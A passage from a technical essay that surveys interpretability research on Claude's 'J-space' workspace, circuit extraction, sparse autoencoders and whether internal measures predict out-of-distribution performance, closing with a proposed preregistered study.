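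- Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 such swaps worked, and 101 did when the researchers made the swap stronger.
- After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, but it went on writing in Spanish when asked to continue it.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers disabled its most active directions across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the J-space for some kinds of reasoning but not for more routine processing.

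*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) assesses how closely the model parallels the brain. Anthropic invited the commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neural version of global workspace theory. In people, information enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden, all-or-nothing burst of widespread activity. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they gave the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the blend, while later ones settled on one country. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble people's.

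The brain sustains a thought through signals that loop between regions, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once and can continue a line of thought only by producing more text. The model also lacks the brain's lasting memory of events. Its J-space holds about six coherent ideas, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, but the two were counted differently, so the figures don't show that the model can hold more at once.

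The study doesn't measure how intelligent the model is. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in models of different ability, and they don't know how it changes with model size or whether small models have one. A workspace makes information available for reasoning, but the reasoning can still be bad. The lens is also incomplete, because it identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token. (The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.)

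### Likeness to a brain as evidence of ability

A one-year-old's brain resembles an adult's far more than any language model does, but many models can add fractions and a one-year-old can't. Resembling a human brain is therefore not sufficient for an ability, nor is it necessary, since a capable system may work differently. Even a single model can reach an answer in more than one way. Disabling the J-space harmed Claude's mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because it could keep the intermediate results in its written text.

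Similarity between a model and the brain is better evidence when researchers know what a brain process contributes to an ability and can show that its counterpart in the model contributes the same thing. The workspace experiments nearly meet this standard for multi-step reasoning, because the theory predicted which tasks a model would do worse on without a workspace, and it was right about several of them. Knowing what a process contributes could also help predict where a model will fail, for example on a problem that requires it to hold an intermediate result without writing it down.

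Differences between a model and the brain can also suggest what to test. For example, a model's connections stay fixed during use, unlike a brain's, so evaluators have a reason to test its long-term memory, as the Hendrycks battery does.

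## Do features and circuits measure intelligence or something else?

Like a test score, a number computed from a model's features or circuits needs evidence of construct validity. It could reflect the model's intelligence, but also the software that found the circuit, the settings a researcher chose, or how easily a person can follow the result. Six objections rest on these possibilities. Some rule out particular measures, but none rules out a measure that reliably predicts what a model will do.

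### Dependence on the tool

Two researchers can extract different circuits from the same model, and each can show that theirs does the task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) tested how much the choice of method matters. They trained models with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks used a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q separately, and five combined several rules. They set the rules and randomised the names, so they knew that differences between circuits didn't come from changes in the task.

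They then tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights forced to zero used the same *attention heads*, the separate units that make up a model's attention mechanism. For each task, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give (8/12).

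Nearly all of this agreement came from a rule for breaking ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose among them in a fixed numerical order, which favoured the same head numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu chose among tied heads at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. These two results give almost no evidence that the models write proofs in much the same way, though a researcher who reported only the original overlap would conclude that they do.

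The problem extends beyond one experiment. Sheng and Fu cite earlier work by Miller, Shi and others in which the choice of method changed how faithful a circuit appeared. They also cite evidence that one model can contain several structurally different circuits that can each support the same task.

Some findings are more stable. Sheng and Fu took models that had been trained differently before reinforcement learning and ranked them by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they extracted the circuits again or represented the attention heads differently. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, explains that comparing heads by number works badly because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 7 to do the same job in two models. He suggests also comparing what components do, when they appear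 in training and how they interact with others. In nine copies of each of four small models, trained from different random starting points, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, and their positions varied much more than their timing.

Better extraction methods also help. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that guarantees a degree of stability. On the small language model GPT-2, its circuits were at least as accurate as those from a standard method and had fewer connections. The method makes a single circuit more trustworthy, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing circuits from two models.

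The objection therefore defeats any measure that counts shared parts without reporting how it breaks ties and how much overlap chance would produce. It is weaker against measures based on what the parts do. A comparison with people would have to be based on what the parts do, because a brain has no attention heads to match with a model's.

### Dictionary size

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder lists. In 2024, Anthropic trained three autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their feature counts are very different, even without the features that were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

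| Entries in the autoencoder | Share never active | Active entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

In the same year, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4, about 7% of which were inactive. By these counts, GPT-4 had about 15 times as many features as Claude 3 Sonnet or about 1.3 times as many, depending on which of Anthropic's autoencoders is used.

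A bigger dictionary may also divide the same knowledge more finely. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten shapes separately. A small autoencoder might find those 20 features, while a large one might find 100, one for each combination, such as "red square". The model would contain the same knowledge in both cases. Barez and colleagues list split features, duplicates and differences between training runs among the known problems with sparse autoencoders. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one feature for every training example, and its size would then measure only the amount of data.

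Scoring models on a fixed list of human concepts avoids much of this, because splitting a concept doesn't raise the score. But a larger dictionary will still tend to find more of the rare concepts, so researchers would have to apply the same method to each model at several dictionary sizes and check that the models' ranking stays the same. A raw feature count is useless for measuring the gap, and a fixed list might at best rank models by the range of concepts they represent.

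### Whether features are the model's real units

The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that everything a model computes consists of operations on features, which are directions in its activations with meanings people can understand. If it were true, a complete catalogue of features would describe everything the model has learned. The weaker claim that models represent some concepts this way has good support, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature that changed how Claude described itself.

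Researchers don't agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings in current use: a single neuron, a direction in the activations, an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary and a node in a circuit. It attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it a working assumption that circuits implement algorithms people can understand, and says the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

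Critics of the strong hypothesis argue that a model's knowledge need not be stored as features. A chess program might always move its knights legally because many small calculations combine to produce that result, with no single pattern that stands for the rule. Some patterns may have a clear function inside the model but correspond to nothing in its input or output, like a counter that records how many times a step has run. Explanations based on features also risk a regress. If a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still need to explain how that feature recognises Arabic.

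One reply is that a measure can work without using the true units. Doctors measured fevers usefully long before anyone knew that temperature reflects the motion of molecules. If changing a pattern reliably changes a model's answers in the expected way, we learn something about how the model produces them, even if a better description exists. This is a good defence of experiments on particular features, but not of scoring a model by the length of its feature catalogue. Two models with equally long catalogues could differ greatly in knowledge they don't store as features, and the score would not reflect the difference.

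### Partial coverage

Anthropic's researchers confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even their largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 also missed much of what the model used. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

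A circuit can look complete until the task changes slightly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components performed worse, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved.

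Barez and colleagues call the lag between models' abilities and researchers' understanding of them the *interpretability gap*. A low internal score could easily reflect this gap rather than the model's distance from human-level intelligence. The problem would probably be worst for the most capable models, because they are the hardest to analyse.

A faithfulness score gives a partial answer by measuring how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop this into something like the share of variance explained in a regression, but says there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete. A circuit with a high score on one set of problems may also score much lower on another.

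This objection holds almost entirely for low scores. Positive findings are safer, because an incomplete search can still find a mechanism that does what the researchers think it does.

### Different mechanisms, same ability

A model may solve a problem correctly using a method unfamiliar to us. The small model that added numbers by rotating angles was right on nearly every new sum, but it would lose marks if we scored models by how closely their methods resemble ours.

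Sometimes a different method does matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that recognised elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape, and fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Looking for fingers works on photographs of people holding fish but should do worse on a fish in a river. The method relies on something that won't always be present, and a person who used it would have the same weakness.

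People also use shortcuts, often without knowing which ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who can't explain why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. Researchers also lack a detailed account of human methods to compare AI systems against.

The objection rules out using likeness to human reasoning as a score. Researchers could still measure something narrower, namely how widely a mechanism keeps working when conditions change. They could estimate this for a model without knowing how people do the same task, then compare the model's actual performance in the new conditions with people's.

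### Readability

OpenAI uses circuit size to measure how easily people can understand a model, and a crude shortcut can be easier to understand than a correct method. For example, the rule "say yes if the first bracket opens" is very simple, but it is a poor way to check whether brackets balance.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the demand for readable explanations is the problem. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they doubt anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases. If a few simple rules were enough to recognise a pedestrian, programmers would have written them down long ago. On this view, much of a model's ability lies in the details a readable account leaves out.

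This argument is stronger against explaining a whole model than against explaining one ability. The rotation circuit, for example, has a short description that covers every case. More importantly, a program can measure whether two tasks depend on the same components even if nobody knows what those components calculate. The argument therefore rules out circuit size as a measure of intelligence, at least on its own, but it barely weakens measures of how much tasks share components.

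### Equal scores, different rules

The main argument for looking inside a model is that behaviour on familiar inputs can hide differences that matter later. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation deliberately. They trained 270 small models to say whether a string of brackets was valid. A model could get every training example right by either of two rules:

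- *Counting*: the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- *Nesting*: it also never closes a bracket that hasn't been opened.

The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The training data contained only strings like these, on which the rules agree, and every model reached at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. Some models consistently followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A smaller group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, although these models didn't use that shortcut on familiar strings.

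The models' attention on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would apply to new ones. In some models, certain attention heads distinguished the places in a string where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, although they scored almost the same as the other models on familiar strings.

But when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. The heads were a sign of how the model worked and didn't simply carry out the rule. That may be enough to predict behaviour, and Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict what it will do from knowledge of its mechanisms. But strengthening those heads to improve the model might make it worse.

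Anyone who thought to test ")(" could also have quickly separated the first two groups without looking inside. Internal evidence is most valuable when nobody knows which new input to try.

### Predicting where a model will fail

Evidence from inside a model is worth collecting only if it improves on simpler predictions. One simpler method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers, because low confidence is often a sign of a mistake. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of method with one based on the model's internal mechanism, mainly using Llama 3 8B.

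In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a given range. The researchers found the internal pattern that carried the result of the comparison on familiar prompts, then changed the prompts, such as by replacing dollar signs with lira signs. To predict whether the model's answer to a changed prompt was right, they copied the pattern from that prompt into the model's processing of familiar ones. If the answers to the familiar prompts changed as they should, the model was probably still using its usual method, so the researchers predicted a correct answer.

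With the new currency signs, the AUROC was 0.86 for this method and 0.63 for the model's confidence (guessing would score 0.5). The method gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests with changed prompts. In one test with longer prompts, confidence did better, scoring 0.93 to the method's 0.86. The method works best when researchers already know how the model does the task, which they rarely do for open-ended work.

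de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested something closer to general ability. A person who can add 44 and 22 can also add "forty-four" and "twenty-two". Language models are less reliable, so the researchers gave 13 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 problems in digits and in the words of three languages. For each model, they found the 1% of units that mattered most for problems in digits, then measured how far the word problems depended on the same units.

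| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Variation in success explained by circuit use | Variation explained by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The last two columns are for Llama 3.1 8B only. "Uncertainty" means how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Circuit use predicted success about as well as uncertainty in English and much worse in the other two languages. It still added some information when the researchers used both, and it did at least as well as classifiers trained to predict success from the model's activations.

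Models whose circuits overlapped more also tended to be better at the word problems. The correlation across models was 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish, but the 0.47 for Italian could have been due to chance. When a model didn't use its circuit for digits, it almost always got the word problem wrong, but using the circuit didn't guarantee a right answer. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting a weakness than for confirming an ability. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the measure works and don't know what the shared units compute.

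Both methods have to run the model on a new problem before predicting whether it gets that problem right. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to make the prediction without using any of the new data. They studied 48 image classifiers that learned to recognise things such as dogs and guitars in three styles of picture, and predicted how well each would do on a fourth. If a classifier learned from photographs, paintings and sketches, for example, the test was on cartoons. Their score is

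average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

where each comparison is between two of the familiar styles. In an invented example, a model's dog circuits might have a similarity of 0.8 across styles and its guitar circuits 0.6. If the similarity between dog and guitar circuits averaged 0.2, the score would be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A high score means that the model recognises a dog in much the same way in a photograph and a painting, and differently from a guitar.

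Ranking the models by this circuit score gave a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on the new style, compared with 0.73 for ranking them by accuracy on held-out pictures in the familiar styles. The circuit score also did better on two larger sets of pictures, with correlations of 0.82 against 0.68 and 0.79 against 0.62. The practical advantage was smaller than these figures suggest, because finding the best model for cartoons would still have meant testing the top five by circuit score, compared with the top seven by ordinary accuracy. The models also clustered by training method, so some of the correlation may come from the circuit score detecting that method.

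This is the most direct evidence that an internal measure can predict performance in new conditions better than a behavioural one. The evidence comes from image classifiers with a fixed set of answers, which are much simpler than a language model, and it does not cover people.

### A study that could decide the matter

In a proper test, researchers would choose one internal measure, such as how much a model reuses its circuits across related tasks, and publish their prediction and exact method before anyone wrote the tasks used to test it. Based on Sheng and Fu's recommendations, the researchers would have to specify which kind of circuit they extract, how they extract it, how they score components and break ties, and what result chance would give. Otherwise they could try several versions and report only the one that worked.

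They would then need a group of language models with similar scores on existing benchmarks but different scores on the internal measure. Forty would be a reasonable minimum. With 13 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, but with 40 the threshold drops to about 0.31. The models should come from several developers, because models from one family may share both circuits and weaknesses.

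A separate team would write the new tasks without seeing the internal results. Some tasks should change only the surface of a familiar problem, as de Varda and colleagues' tasks did, and others should require the model to combine abilities in ways its training is unlikely to have covered. People would take the same tasks under the same conditions, and their scores would provide the human baseline. Researchers could then test whether the internal measure predicts the gap between each model and that baseline, without having to find circuits in human brains.

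The comparison with behaviour has to be fair. It should use the models' benchmark scores, their confidence, how consistently they answer reworded questions, and a profile like ADeLe's that predicts success from what each item demands. The behavioural team should have as much time and computing power as the interpretability team. An analyst could then fit

new score = *a* + *b* × behavioural prediction + *c* × internal measure

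on half of the models and use it to predict the scores of the rest. If the behavioural prediction alone missed by an average of eight percentage points and adding the internal measure reduced this to five, the measure would have shown its value. A reduction from 8 to 7.9 wouldn't justify the expense. The researchers should state in advance how large an improvement would count as success.

Researchers should also repeat the study with newer models. Once developers know that a high reuse score looks good, they could train for it directly, which might raise the score without improving performance on new tasks.

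Nobody appears to have carried out such a study. De Varda and colleagues compared an internal measure with confidence in language models, and Banerjee and colleagues predicted performance on a new kind of input from familiar data. The missing steps are registering the measure before the new tasks exist, testing recent leading models, and including people. Including people would be the easiest, since adding two numbers written as words needs no special equipment.
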